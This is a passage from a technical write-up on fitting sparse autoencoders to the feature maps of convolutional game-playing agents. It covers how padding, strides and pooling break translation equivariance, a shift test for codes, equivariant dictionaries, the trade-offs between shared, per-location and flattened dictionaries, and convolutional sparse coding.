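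Boundary effects reach further into the image as networks get deeper. Kayhan and van Gemert placed small photographs in one of two corners of a black square, then added wider and wider black borders around the square. ResNet-18, a common image classifier, could still tell the corners apart with a 128-pixel border, which is wider than the distance from any pixel of an ordinary 224-pixel input to its nearest edge. A network restricted to receptive fields of 33 × 33 pixels could not tell them apart far from the boundary.

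The effect of padding is easiest to see on a blank image. In *Mind the Pad*, Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) fed zeros to a traffic-light detector and averaged each layer's channels. The first layer's map was constant, but the second had a frame one pixel wide around its edge, because the first layer's biases had made its output non-zero while the padding around it was still zero. The frame thickened with depth, and from the eighth activation layer it began to spread inwards. In real scenes, the detector gave a clearly visible traffic light a score of 7% when it lay in a certain band of the image, and shifting the picture up or down restored a high score.

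The Sokoban architecture that Guez, Mirza and colleagues introduced in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019) includes a channel with ones on the boundary and zeros inside, so that the network can tell where the edge is. The agent in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) has the same channel. The closely related agent in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses 3 × 3 filters with zero padding, and runs its three ConvLSTM layers three times per time step. Each of these nine successive convolutions can carry information one square further, and no square of a 10 × 10 board is more than five squares from the padding, so information about the edge can reach the whole board before the agent makes its first move.

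A shared dictionary trained on such a map should contain latents that fire only at borders. These aren't failures of the SAE, since some individual filters already behave this way. Garcia-Gasulla, Gimenez-Abalos and Martin-Torres (2023), in *Padding Aware Neurons*, compared each filter's activations on the outermost rows and columns with its most extreme activations elsewhere. In GoogLeNet (InceptionV1), they found 58 border detectors, or 1.7% of the filters they examined. About three quarters of the detectors across their networks responded to a single side. The count depends heavily on the threshold, and loosening it from 0.5 to 0.4 raised the number of detectors in ResNet-50 from 81 to 193. But the examples they examined closely stopped detecting the border when reflected pixels replaced the zero padding.

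The clearest evidence of how an SAE handles position comes from vision transformers, which divide an image into patches. Some add a learned position vector to each patch, a much more direct signal than padding. Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (*How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, 2026) trained SAEs on four such networks, with one dictionary for all 196 patches. About 20 of the 3,840 latents were tied to position, and in the network they studied most closely, nearly all of these covered a band of one or two adjacent rows or columns. A linear probe identified a patch's exact position 99.7% of the time in the intact network, 22.9% after they zeroed those latents, and 99.1% after they zeroed the same number of random ones.

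A dictionary that never receives coordinates can therefore still represent position in a small group of separate latents, which lets the "box" latents stay free of position. It can also learn a less convenient latent that combines the two, such as "box against the left wall". The L1 penalty favours this combined latent if the agent's directions for boxes and for the left edge are often active together.

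### Stride and pooling

Zhang illustrates the effect of a stride with a row of eight values, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. Max pooling with windows of two and a stride of 2 turns it into 0, 1, 0, 1. If the row is shifted by one, the same pooling gives 1, 1, 1, 1, which is not a shifted version of the first output. Taking the maximum in a sliding window would preserve equivariance, but the stride then discards every other result, which breaks it. Zhang measured this in VGG, another image classifier, using wrap-around shifts and convolutions to exclude edge effects. Equivariance was perfect up to the first subsampling. After that, only shifts by multiples of 2 carried over exactly, and each further subsampling doubled the required multiple.

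The usual Procgen network pools three times, so $N = 8$ for its last map. Moving a sprite by 8 pixels shifts its activations by one position, but moving it by 3 pixels changes the vectors themselves. A sprite can have 64 alignments within an 8 × 8 cell, and each may produce a different vector. A shared dictionary may therefore learn several latents for one object, each covering some of the alignments, and a latent can turn on and off as the object moves. A researcher could easily mistake such a latent for a detector of motion or of a particular location. The Sokoban network has no stride and one pixel per tile, so $N = 1$ and this problem doesn't arise.

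Strides can also make padding uneven. Alsallakh and colleagues show that a 3 × 3 window with a stride of 2 and one row of padding uses the padding evenly only if the input map has an odd size. With the standard 224-pixel input, ResNet's padding takes effect only at the top and left. Procgen's maps have even sizes (64, 32 and 16), so pooling with such windows treats opposite edges differently. The Sokoban agent of Taufeeque and colleagues is also asymmetric, because its encoder uses 4 × 4 filters. Keeping a 10 × 10 map at that size takes three extra rows, which can't be split equally between top and bottom. Left-border and right-border latents therefore need not be mirror images.

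### Global pooling and the fully connected head

The Sokoban agents use a mechanism that Guez and colleagues call pool-and-inject. It takes the mean and maximum of every channel over the whole board, applies a linear transformation, and feeds the result back in at every position. This would be perfectly equivariant on a wrap-around grid, since a shift changes neither the mean nor the maximum. On a real board, a shift pushes some content out and brings other content in, which changes the pooled values and therefore affects all 100 positions, including those in the centre.

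Position can also survive pooling. *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021) finds that the channels can still encode it after the spatial axes are gone. If a channel responds to boxes at the left edge, its maximum carries that information to every square on the board. In a shared dictionary, I would look for these signals in latents that fire at the same strength across the whole board.

The fully connected head leaves the feature map alone and changes what the map does. Let $V_{i,j}$ be the block of weights that connects position $(i,j)$ to the 256 units after the flattening. A latent $m$ with atom $d_m$ contributes

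$$\sum_{i,j} z_{i,j,m}\, V_{i,j}\, d_m$$

to the inputs of those units. The atom is the same everywhere, but $V_{i,j}\,d_m$ is not, so a latent has one meaning and 64 possible effects in the usual Procgen network. Switching it off everywhere measures only the sum, in which opposite effects on the left and right can cancel. Interventions on a shared dictionary should therefore report effects by position.

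To measure how much this matters to behaviour, Trumpp and colleagues moved the player and the other characters over a fixed background in the Procgen game Bigfish and recorded how much the action probabilities changed. They changed substantially in the usual network, and much less in a network that averages each channel over all positions before the head, which forces every $V_{i,j}$ to be the same. The averaging network also generalised better to new levels, with the largest gains in games whose view isn't centred on the player. Because the comparison is between whole agents trained separately, it doesn't show how much of the sensitivity comes from the head and how much from the maps.

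### Levels that put things in the same places

An agent may treat locations differently even if its architecture permits equivariance. *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation* (2021) reports that when each handwritten letter appeared only in its own part of the canvas during training, the network recognised it only there, even though the letters together covered the whole canvas. Networks learned to ignore location when training objects appeared all over the canvas. *Quantifying Translation-Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) likewise found that shifted training examples mattered more for invariance than the choice of architecture.

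Game levels have many such regularities. The outer ring of a walled room is always wall, and a maze generator may keep the cheese near one corner. Trumpp and colleagues list four Procgen games (Caveflyer, Coinrun, Jumper and Ninja) in which the player stays at a fixed point on the screen.

When cheese appears only in the top right, a latent in the shared dictionary that fires only there may encode either the location or the cheese, and its activation map looks the same in both cases. A single atom may even encode both, because the SAE has never had to reconstruct one without the other. Telling these cases apart requires moving the cheese, since more frames from the same levels would still show it in the top right.

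### A shift test

Zhang compares feature maps before and after a shift, and the same comparison works for codes:

1. Choose an observation $x$ and produce a copy $x'$ shifted by the total stride, 8 pixels for the last map in Procgen or one tile in Sokoban.
2. Run the agent on both and encode the two maps, giving $z$ and $z'$.
3. Discard the positions whose counterparts have left the grid, and sort the rest into rings by their distance from the border.
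4. For each ring $R$, compute

$$\epsilon(R) = \frac{\sum_{(i,j)\in R} \lVert z'_{i,j} - z_{i-p,\,j-q} \rVert_2^2}{\sum_{(i,j)\in R} \lVert z_{i-p,\,j-q} \rVert_2^2}.$$

An error of 0 means the codes moved exactly as equivariance requires. Two codes of equal length with no active latents in common give an error of 2. Comparing $x$ with an unrelated observation gives a more realistic ceiling.

Averaging the error separately for each ring shows how it changes from the border to the centre, which a single average would hide. On an 8 × 8 map, 28 of the 64 positions lie on the border and only 4 in the innermost ring. Padding may affect even those 4, because the receptive fields in the last map of the usual Procgen network are more than twice as wide as the 64-pixel image. An error that falls towards the centre suggests that padding is the cause, while an equal error everywhere in the Sokoban agent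 would suggest pool-and-inject. In Procgen, repeating the test with shifts of 1 to 7 pixels, each compared with the nearest whole position, shows how much error the stride adds.

It is better to make the shifted copy by taking a shifted crop from a larger rendering than by wrapping the image around, which puts a seam through the scene. In Sokoban, a level whose right-hand wall is two tiles thick can be moved one tile to the right and stay legal if a new column of wall is added on the left. Both the original and shifted runs should start at the beginning of an episode, because otherwise the agent's memory would still hold the unshifted board. In Coinrun or Ninja, a shift puts the player where the agent has never seen it, so a large error there is little evidence of a large error in ordinary play.

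The test should also include the equivariance error of the raw activations. A tiny change in an activation vector can push a latent past its threshold or change which latents a TopK keeps, so the codes can appear less equivariant than the agent's feature map is. An SAE trained with a pooled budget needs its fixed threshold for this test too.

It also helps to test the network on a blank observation. An equivariant network would give the same vector at every position, so any latent that varies across the grid is responding to the edge. This distinguishes border latents from wall latents, which comparing the border and centre of ordinary Sokoban frames can't do. However, blank images are unlike anything in training, so a latent that is inactive on them may still respond to the edge during play.

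*The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) shows that tests that use whole-pixel shifts miss aliasing, the distortion that arises when a grid is too coarse for the detail in it. A network with a perfect score may therefore still have aliasing, which both strides and nonlinear layers cause. Missing it hardly matters for Sokoban, where everything moves by whole tiles, but does matter for a game that draws its sprites at fractions of a pixel.

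### Dictionaries with a symmetry built in

Some researchers build a symmetry into the dictionary instead of testing for it afterwards. They do this for rotations and reflections, which a convolutional network has to learn because it shares filters across positions but not orientations.

A crosscoder is a relative of the SAE that reconstructs activations from several layers or models with one code. Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, replaces the layers with transformed copies of the same image. Let $G$ be the set of transformations and $a(gI)$ the activation for the image $I$ after transformation $g$. The encoder receives only the activation for the original image, and the decoder has to predict all of them:

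$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e\,a(I) + b_e\big), \qquad \big[\hat{a}(gI) : g \in G\big] = W_d\,f + b_d.$$

The loss is the squared error plus the L1 penalty scaled by atom length. Each atom now has $|G|$ blocks, one for each transformation, which show how the feature looks when the image is rotated.

Gorton applied this to the layer mixed3b of InceptionV1 with 16 rotations, each with and without a reflection, so every atom had 32 blocks. The training data came from 10 points per image, tracked as the image rotated. A circular mask excluded points near the edge. Comparing an atom's blocks reveals the symmetry of its feature. As expected, a curve detector's blocks matched again only after a full turn, and a line detector's after half a turn.

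On a two-dimensional plot, the crosscoder's atoms also formed clearer families (curves, lines, corners) than those of an ordinary SAE. This comparison is weak because Gorton rotated one atom in each crosscoder pair to match the other as well as possible before measuring their similarity, but did not do this for the SAE. Some of the clarity may therefore come from the measure. The paper also gives no numerical score for the clusters.

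Erdogan and Lucic (2025), in *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders*, avoid storing a block for every transformation. They assume that transforming the input changes the activation $\psi(x)$ by a fixed linear map $\rho(g)$ and leaves the code alone:

$$\psi(gx) = \rho(g)\,\psi(x) = \sum_i z(x)_i\,\rho(g)\,D_i,$$

where the $D_i$ are the atoms. One version of their SAE learns to reconstruct the activation of an upright image from that of a rotated one, by minimising $\lVert \psi(x) - D(E(\psi(gx))) \rVert_2^2$. Two others reconstruct upright images only and add a penalty when rotation changes the code or the output. Separately, they fit a matrix $M$ for one step of rotation, so that $M^p \psi(x)$ approximates the activation after $p$ steps. The SAE supplies what is in the image and $M$ turns it.

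Erdogan and Lucic's toy model has 16-dimensional activations and between 8 and 32 known features, with a matrix that transforms all of them together. The equivariant SAEs reconstructed worse than ordinary ones. But as the features grew more crowded, the equivariant SAEs' atoms matched the true features better and their latents detected them more accurately. Erdogan and Lucic suspect the ordinary SAEs reduced their error with atoms that match no true feature but help reconstruct many unrelated inputs.

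The next experiment used drawings of simple shapes, with quarter turns and flips. A learned matrix explained at least 97% of the variance of the transformed activations in all three base networks. In the convolutional network, assuming no change explained only about 20%. The researchers then trained probes to answer 180 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a given shape was present, or present in a given orientation. Averaged over the base networks, an equivariant SAE gave the best probe in 79 of 80 comparisons with ordinary SAEs and a variant called archetypal SAEs. Baselines with four times as many latents, enough for a separate latent per quarter turn, still performed worse.

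Part of the equivariant SAE's lead may come from extra information. Choosing the right power of $M$ requires knowing how far the image has turned, which helps with any question about orientation. With quarter turns, $k = 8$ and eight latents per probe, the best equivariant SAE had an F1 score (where 1 is perfect) of 0.84 on whether a shape was present, against 0.78 for the ordinary SAE. On shape and orientation together, the scores were 0.87 and 0.75. The smaller gain, on shape alone, is the safer estimate of the benefit from equivariance.

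On photographs of galaxies and blood cells, the equivariant SAEs again gave the most accurate probes and generally the worse reconstructions. The galaxy experiment is the closest to the game-agent setting, because it treated the channel vector at each position of a ConvNeXt map as a separate sample, as a shared dictionary does. Ranking its three equivariant versions by reconstruction gave the reverse of their order by probe accuracy. But the labels, galaxy shape and cell type, don't depend on rotation, so codes trained to ignore rotation should predict them well. In the shapes experiment, the equivariant SAEs tended to reconstruct better for two of the three base networks.

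### What carries over to translation

For a shift by whole positions, the map $\rho$ is $T_{p,q}$ itself, which moves vectors between positions without changing their channels, so there is no matrix to learn. A shared dictionary already has the structure that Erdogan and Lucic construct for rotation, with one atom per feature and a known rule for moving it. Their method would add nothing where the agent is equivariant, and where padding breaks the symmetry, no single rule would be correct for all positions.

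The probe results are therefore only indirect evidence that a shared dictionary beats a per-location one. They suggest by analogy that an SAE can go wrong when it must learn every transformed copy of a feature separately, even if it has enough latents for all the copies. An SAE trained on whole flattened maps must learn translated copies this way. The results are also a good reason not to choose between dictionaries on explained variance alone.

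A group crosscoder for shifts would be redundant in a different way. If it followed the same point of the image as the image moved, the blocks of each atom would be identical in an equivariant map, and differences between them would measure the agent's failures of equivariance. If it stayed at one position instead, each shift would bring a different neighbour to that position, so its atoms would be patterns over several positions, much like convolutional atoms.

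A learned matrix might help with shifts smaller than the stride. In the Procgen network, moving an object 8 pixels brings it back to the same alignment one feature-map position further on, so the alignments form a cycle of eight in each direction. Erdogan and Lucic's method handles this kind of symmetry, a product of two cycles. Max pooling may be too nonlinear for one matrix to predict how the vectors change from pixel to pixel, but fitting $M$ on shifted frames and checking its explained variance would be an easy way to test this.

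## A separate dictionary for each position, or one for the whole map

Padding, strides and level layouts can make an agent treat one part of the grid differently from another, and a shared dictionary has to describe these differences with the same atoms at every position. Fitting a separate SAE to each position, or a single SAE to the whole map, removes that restriction.

### Two ways to stop sharing

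A researcher builds per-location dictionaries by training an ordinary SAE for each position, using only the activation vectors from that position. The Sokoban map has 100 positions, so this takes 100 SAEs. Each has its own weights and biases and receives one vector of 32 numbers per frame.

In the flattened design, the researcher turns each map into a list of 3,200 numbers and trains one SAE on these lists. Each atom is a fixed 10 × 10 × 32 pattern, which its latent adds across all 100 positions at once.

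A flattened SAE whose weights never connect two different positions is a set of per-location dictionaries, and if those are identical, they amount to one shared dictionary. With an L1 penalty and enough latents, the flattened SAE's lowest possible training loss is therefore no higher than that of the other two designs, but training may not reach it. *Revisiting Spatial Invariance with Low-Rank Local Connectivity* (Elsayed, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2020) describes the same problem for locally connected layers, which are like convolutional layers but with separate filters at each position. Such a layer could learn the same filters everywhere, but in practice it overfits the training data and usually performs worse than a convolution.

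### Weights and samples

With expansion factor $E$, the encoder and decoder together have $2EC^2$ weights in a shared dictionary, $2EC^2HW$ in a set of per-location dictionaries and $2EC^2(HW)^2$ in a flattened SAE. The flattened SAE's count grows with the square of the number of positions because every latent connects to every position. The table gives the totals, including biases, for the Sokoban map with $E = 16$ and assumes a million frames of training data.

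| Design | Latents | Weights | Samples per weight | Activation values per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 512 | 33,312 | 3,000 | 96,000 |
| Per-location | 51,200 | 3,331,200 | 30 | 960 |
| Flattened | 51,200 | 327,734,400 | 0.003 | 10 |

All three designs produce a code of 51,200 values per map, since the shared dictionary evaluates its 512 latents at each of 100 positions. The column for samples exaggerates the flattened SAE's disadvantage, because each of its samples contains 3,200 numbers rather than 32. Counting activation values is fairer, and the flattened SAE still has about ten thousand times fewer of them per weight than the shared dictionary. Both columns somewhat overstate the shared dictionary's advantage, because the 100 vectors from one map overlap in content.

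A per-location dictionary has far fewer examples of a box to learn from than a shared one. The outer ring of a Sokoban level is always wall, so the four boxes move among at most 64 squares. A million frames give a shared dictionary 4 million vectors from squares with a box. A per-location dictionary gets 62,500 on average, and many of these are near-copies from successive frames in which the box didn't move.

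An agent can always generate more data by playing more levels, though this takes more compute. To match the shared dictionary's ratio of activation values to weights, the per-location design would need 100 million frames and the flattened one nearly 10 billion. A researcher could also reduce the flattened SAE to 512 latents, which would give it about 3.3 million weights but leave only eight latents for each square a box can occupy.

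### What the extra weights can capture

A separate dictionary for each position can learn different atoms for the same feature if, for example, the agent represents a box against the left wall along a slightly different direction from a box in the open. Each position also has its own $b_{\text{pre}}$, which absorbs any constant pattern that padding leaves around the edge, so no latent has to reconstruct it.

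A flattened SAE can also represent information that the agent spreads over the whole map with a smaller L1 penalty. Suppose the pool-and-inject mechanism adds the same vector of length 1 at all 100 positions. With a shared dictionary, a latent must take the value 1 at every position, so the L1 penalty is 100. A flattened SAE needs only one active latent. Its atom consists of 100 copies of the vector, scaled down so that the whole atom has length 1. The latent must therefore take the value $\sqrt{100} = 10$, which is also the penalty.

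The L1 penalty's preference for combined atoms, which also affected the curve detectors in InceptionV1, rewards combinations that mean nothing, such as two boxes on two particular squares. In fact, memorising entire maps is the cheapest code of all. If the atoms have length 1 and reconstruct $x$ exactly (leaving out $b_{\text{pre}}$), then

$$\sum_m z_m \;\ge\; \Big\lVert \sum_m z_m d_m \Big\rVert = \lVert x \rVert,$$

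and a single atom that points along $x$ reaches this minimum. With 51,200 latents, an SAE has enough atoms to store every frame of about 1,700 episodes of 30 steps. Only a test on separate levels would expose this.

A shared dictionary can also learn some of these things. In *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, Poupart (2024) trained an SAE variant on Leela Chess Zero, a convolutional chess network, with one dictionary of 2,048 latents for all squares. One latent fired mostly at the corner square a1. Another fired on almost every square along one particular line of play but did not fire on an arbitrary other board. Poupart lists both as unwanted, but the a1 latent, like the position latents in vision transformers, weakens the case for a separate dictionary at each of the 64 squares.

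### Matching atoms across positions

If each position has its own SAE, latent 7 might mark boxes at one square and walls at the next, because training puts each SAE's latents in an arbitrary order. Mapping where the "box" latent is active then requires first working out which latents correspond across positions. A shared dictionary avoids this by using the same weights everywhere. In a flattened SAE, "box here" and "box one square to the right" might be latents 7 and 30,112, with nothing to link them.

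The usual repair is to match atoms by cosine similarity. For the dictionaries at positions $p$ and $q$, one looks for the one-to-one pairing $\pi$ that maximises

$$\sum_m \cos\big(d_m^{(p)},\, d_{\pi(m)}^{(q)}\big).$$

This is possible because both dictionaries describe the same 32 channels. A flattened SAE would require shifting one atom's pattern across the grid before comparing it with another's. Paulo and Belrose (2025) find the best pairing with the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. Taking each atom's nearest neighbour is simpler and gives almost the same matches, according to *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026). *Mechanistic Permutability* (2024), which matches latents across the layers of a language model, found that comparing atoms alone worked about as well as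 comparing atoms and encoder weights together, while comparing encoder weights alone worked poorly. With 100 positions, it seems best to match every dictionary to one reference, such as a shared dictionary trained on the same maps, because errors can build up when each dictionary is matched to its neighbour in turn.

Latents from SAEs trained at two positions can fail to match even if the agent represents the same things at both, because the random seed also affects which latents an SAE learns. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs on the same language-model activations in the same order, changing only the seed. They counted a latent as shared if matching by atom and matching by encoder weights gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in both. Only 42% of latents were shared, and 30% in a larger model with a larger SAE. SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK ones, and smaller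 SAEs more than larger ones, so dictionaries of 512 latents might agree more. A useful control would be to train two SAEs with different seeds at the *same* square and measure their match rate. Only a lower match rate between squares would suggest that the agent represents something differently at the two positions.

Starting all 100 SAEs from the same initial weights would probably raise the match rate, but part of the agreement would then come from the shared starting point. Paulo and Belrose suspect that this helped matching in *Mechanistic Permutability*, where all the SAEs started from one seed.

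High similarity can also be accidental when there are few channels. Among 512 random directions in 32 dimensions, the closest to a given atom typically has a cosine of about 0.5, safely below 0.7. But if the activations vary mainly in 8 of the 32 dimensions, a random atom has about nine neighbours above 0.7. Directions that form a loop cause a similar problem. If two dictionaries each divide a circle of directions among eight atoms, and one set sits halfway between the other, every atom has a partner with a cosine of 0.92, but partners respond to different ranges.

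Even atoms that point in exactly the same direction can belong to latents that fire on different inputs. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested this on two image transformers, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed a latent's contribution from a layer, then separately removed the contribution of its match in an SAE trained from another seed, and compared the changes in the network's output. A pair passed if the two changes differed by at most half the size of the first change. In three settings, 12%, 41% and 70% of pairs passed. No pairs passed when Li shuffled the matches.

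Li also gives a cheaper check, which compares what the two latents add at the SAE's own layer. Relative to the first latent's contribution, the squared difference is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho,$$

where $c$ is the cosine between the atoms, $\rho$ the cosine between the two latents' activations over all the samples, and $r$ the ratio of their overall sizes. With $c = r = 1$ and $\rho = 0.8$, the difference is 0.4, well over the limit of 0.25, although the atoms are identical. This check predicted the outcome of the full test wrongly for at most 1.3% of pairs in each setting. It requires both SAEs to process the same vectors, but that is easy to arrange on a grid, since the SAE from one square can run on vectors from another.

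Some latents have no true counterpart in another position's dictionary. For example, boxes never occupy the outer ring of Sokoban maps, but one-to-one matching will still pair the "box" latent from the centre with some latent from a dictionary fitted to that ring. Matching therefore needs a minimum similarity, and pairs below it should be rejected.

### Compromises

The smallest change is to keep one dictionary and let the bias vary by position:

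$$\hat{a}_{i,j} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z_{i,j} + b_{\text{pre}} + r_i + c_j,$$

where $r_i$ and $c_j$ are vectors of 32 numbers for the row and the column. The encoder subtracts the same terms. Elsayed and colleagues build a varying bias from rows and columns in this way for network layers. On the Sokoban map it adds 640 numbers to the 33,312, and a free bias at every position would add 3,200. Either can absorb much of a constant frame from padding. Neither helps if the direction for "box" itself changes near the edge. There is also a trap in Sokoban. A bias fitted to the outer ring absorbs the wall along with the padding, so the same wall tile activates a latent in the middle of the board and none at the edge.

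Elsayed and colleagues go further by giving each position its own mixture of a few shared filter banks. For a dictionary, the atom of latent $m$ would become

$$d_m^{(i,j)} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{i,j}^{(k)}\, d_m^{(k)},$$

rescaled to length 1. With two full dictionaries and mixing weights built from rows and columns, this takes about 67,000 weights. Latent 7 keeps its number everywhere, and its atom can change across the board, so there is less need for matching. In small image classifiers, the mixed filters gave higher accuracy than both full sharing and none on three datasets. That is encouraging for partial sharing, but those networks learned to predict labels rather than to find sparse codes.

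*SharedSAE* (Lei and Yao, 2026) makes a related compromise in an image generator, across network blocks instead of positions. It fits one dictionary to four blocks, with a small correction to each block's activations before the encoder. The shared dictionary left 40.0% of the variance unexplained, against 49.2% for four separate dictionaries, and had 28.1 million parameters instead of 104.9 million. These results aren't directly comparable, because the separate SAEs came from earlier work on a one-step version of the generator and were run on that version, while the shared one covered all 50 steps of the full version. The corrections also act only on the encoder's input, so they can change when a latent fires at a given block but not the atom it adds.

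Another option is one dictionary per region. In Sokoban, the obvious split is the 36 border positions and the 64 inside, which doubles the weights to 66,624 and still gives each dictionary tens of millions of samples from a million frames. Positions within a region still share features, and only two dictionaries need matching. If the left and right borders differ, the map can be split into four corners, four sides and an interior, which takes nine dictionaries and about 300,000 weights. The shift test can suggest how wide the border should be. In the last map of the usual Procgen network, however, padding may affect every position, which would leave no interior free of its effects.

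Before trying any of these, it makes sense to train a shared dictionary and plot its reconstruction error by position. High error around the border would justify fitting the border positions separately. If the error is even across the grid, better reconstruction alone is a poor reason to split the dictionary.

### Indirect evidence from agents

No published study appears to have fitted per-location dictionaries or a flattened SAE to the feature maps of a convolutional agent. Taufeeque et al. and *how does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* both used shared dictionaries, so the evidence on the alternatives is indirect.

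The Sokoban probes for the value estimate look at first like an argument for the flattened design, since probes that read the whole board did far better than probes that read single squares. But probes that read only the average over all squares reached an $R^2$ of 95.2% to 99.5%, close to the 97.7% to 99.7% for the whole board, and a linear probe on an average is the same as one set of weights applied at every square:

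$$w \cdot \Big(\frac{1}{100}\sum_{i,j} a_{i,j}\Big) + b = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{i,j} w \cdot a_{i,j} + b.$$

The value estimate therefore needs information from the whole board but almost no position-specific weights. A shared dictionary followed by a sum over positions could supply that information. Taufeeque and colleagues think the probes indirectly count the squares the agent will step on, and this count nearly determines the value because each step reduces the reward by 0.1.

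A total is an easy case for a shared dictionary, and the choice of a move might depend more on how the board is arranged. Even so, the same researchers predicted the action of the original fully connected head 83% of the time with position-free readings. They applied next-action probes at every square and pooled the results over the board with seven fitted parameters. The other 17% may reflect place-specific information, though it could also arise because the pooling is cruder than the original head.

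The closest work to a flattened SAE on an agent fitted SAEs to a layer after the flattening. *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks’ Effectiveness* (DuPlessie, 2026) trained 24 deep Q-networks to play the Atari game Ms. Pacman and fitted an SAE to a fully connected layer of 512 units in each. A deep Q-network estimates the future reward of each action and chooses the action with the highest estimate. Each SAE had 2,048 latents and kept $k = 50$ active.

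An early talk, *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning Models* (2024), reported almost 80% dead latents in one SAE, and the published paper gives 70–85%. In 17 of the 24 SAEs, fewer latents were alive than the layer had units. DuPlessie suggests that the game may need only so many features, since the best players' SAEs tended to have a moderate number of live latents, between 400 and 550 according to a later talk, *Characterizing Interpretable Features of Reinforcement Learning Models* (2025). But the curve fitted to this relationship explains only a third of the variation in scores. The training recipe also lists no step to revive dead latents, and Gao and colleagues saw comparable proportions of dead latents in language-model SAEs trained without one. The dead latents are therefore poor evidence against whole-map dictionaries as such, but they do make the live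 ones fire more often. When 80% are dead, the 50 latents active on each frame come from about 410 live ones, so each live latent fires on 12% of frames on average. DuPlessie considers a latent unlikely to be interpretable above about 10%.

The individual latents give clearer evidence about location. One fired most strongly when the player was leaving the bottom-right corner after collecting a power-up. Another responded both to the player heading for the power-up in the top-right corner and to a chance to eat a ghost nearby. These latents combine an event with a location, so an SAE may need a separate latent for each corner where the same event can happen. In Ms. Pacman, those separate latents may reflect a real difference, because the best move out of a corner depends on which corner it is.

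## Atoms that extend over several positions

Each atom in a shared or per-location dictionary covers one position, while each atom of a flattened SAE covers the whole map. A convolutional atom covers a small block of positions and can appear anywhere on the grid. Signal-processing researchers worked out how to fit such dictionaries, mostly to photographs and electrical recordings, years before SAEs became popular, and much of what they learned applies to feature maps.

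### Convolutional sparse coding

Convolutional sparse coding describes a signal as a sum of small patterns, each convolved with a sparse map of where the pattern occurs. For a feature map $a$,

$$a \approx \sum_{m=1}^{n} d_m * z_m,$$

where $d_m$ is an atom of 3 × 3 × $C$ numbers and $z_m$ is the map of latent $m$, which is zero almost everywhere. The convolution places a copy of the atom wherever $z_m$ is non-zero, multiplied by the value there, and copies that overlap add up. Fitting the dictionary means minimising

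$$\frac{1}{2}\Big\lVert a - \sum_m d_m * z_m \Big\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_m \lVert z_m \rVert_1, \qquad \lVert d_m \rVert_2 \le 1,$$

summed over the training maps. This is hard to solve for atoms and codes together, but each half is a convex problem when the other is fixed, so the classical algorithms alternate between the two.

Simon and Elad (2019), in *Rethinking the CSC Model for Natural Images*, write the same model as $x = Dz$, where $D$ has one column for each placement of each atom. For 512 atoms on the Sokoban map, $D$ has 51,200 columns of 3,200 numbers. The flattened SAE's decoder is the same size, but the columns of $D$ are all shifted copies of 512 small patterns.

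Many columns of $D$ resemble each other, because an atom overlaps with its own shifted copies. Let $\mu$ be the largest absolute cosine between any two columns. An earlier theorem that Simon and Elad use guarantees a unique code if every neighbourhood contains fewer than

$$\frac{1}{2}\Big(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\Big)$$

active latents. For 3 × 3 atoms, a neighbourhood is a block of 5 × 5 placements. Consider an atom with the same vector at all nine positions. It shares six of them with its copy one step to the side, so the cosine is 2/3 and the bound is 1.25. The guarantee then allows only one active latent in any 5 × 5 block. Codes can still be unique when the condition fails, but nothing promises it.

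Simon and Elad use this bound to explain why convolutional sparse coding handles texture well but is poor at removing noise from whole photographs. Photographs have large smooth regions, which need smooth atoms, and a smooth atom is similar to shifted copies of itself. The successful applications subtracted the smooth part of the image first.

A feature map can have the same problem if its average activation is large. In one robot that *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) studies, an offset common to all activation vectors made up 88 to 95% of their length. No sparsity penalty gave a dictionary of the intended sparsity until the researchers subtracted the mean. Their SAE encodes single vectors. In a convolutional SAE, an offset of that size would also encourage constant atoms, which are among the hardest to place. Subtracting the mean first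 therefore seems even more important in the convolutional case.

### Computing the code

With the atoms fixed, the standard way to find the code is the iterative shrinkage and thresholding algorithm (ISTA). For non-negative codes, it starts from $z^{(0)} = 0$ and repeats

$$z^{(t+1)} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(z^{(t)} + \frac{1}{L} D^{\top}\big(x - D z^{(t)}\big) - \frac{\lambda}{L}\Big),$$

where $L$ is at least the largest eigenvalue of $D^\top D$. Each step decodes the current code, subtracts the result from the map, and compares the remaining error with every atom at every placement. It then adds a fraction of these scores to the code, lowers everything by a threshold and sets negative values to zero. Nobody has to store $D$, since multiplying by $D^\top$ is an ordinary convolution and multiplying by $D$ is a transposed convolution, the operation that places the atoms.

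The first step gives $\mathrm{ReLU}(D^\top x/L - \lambda/L)$. This is an SAE encoder with a negative bias, and its weights are the decoder's, transposed and rescaled. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) also approaches today's SAEs from sparse coding and treats their encoder as a one-layer network trained on the sparse-coding loss.

The later steps let latents compete. *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding* (Gregor and LeCun, 2010) gives the example of two filters for edges of similar orientation. If an edge matches the first filter almost perfectly, only that filter is needed, but a one-pass encoder activates both because it computes each latent's value independently of the other's. In a convolutional dictionary, copies of a smooth atom shifted by one position are near-duplicates of this kind.

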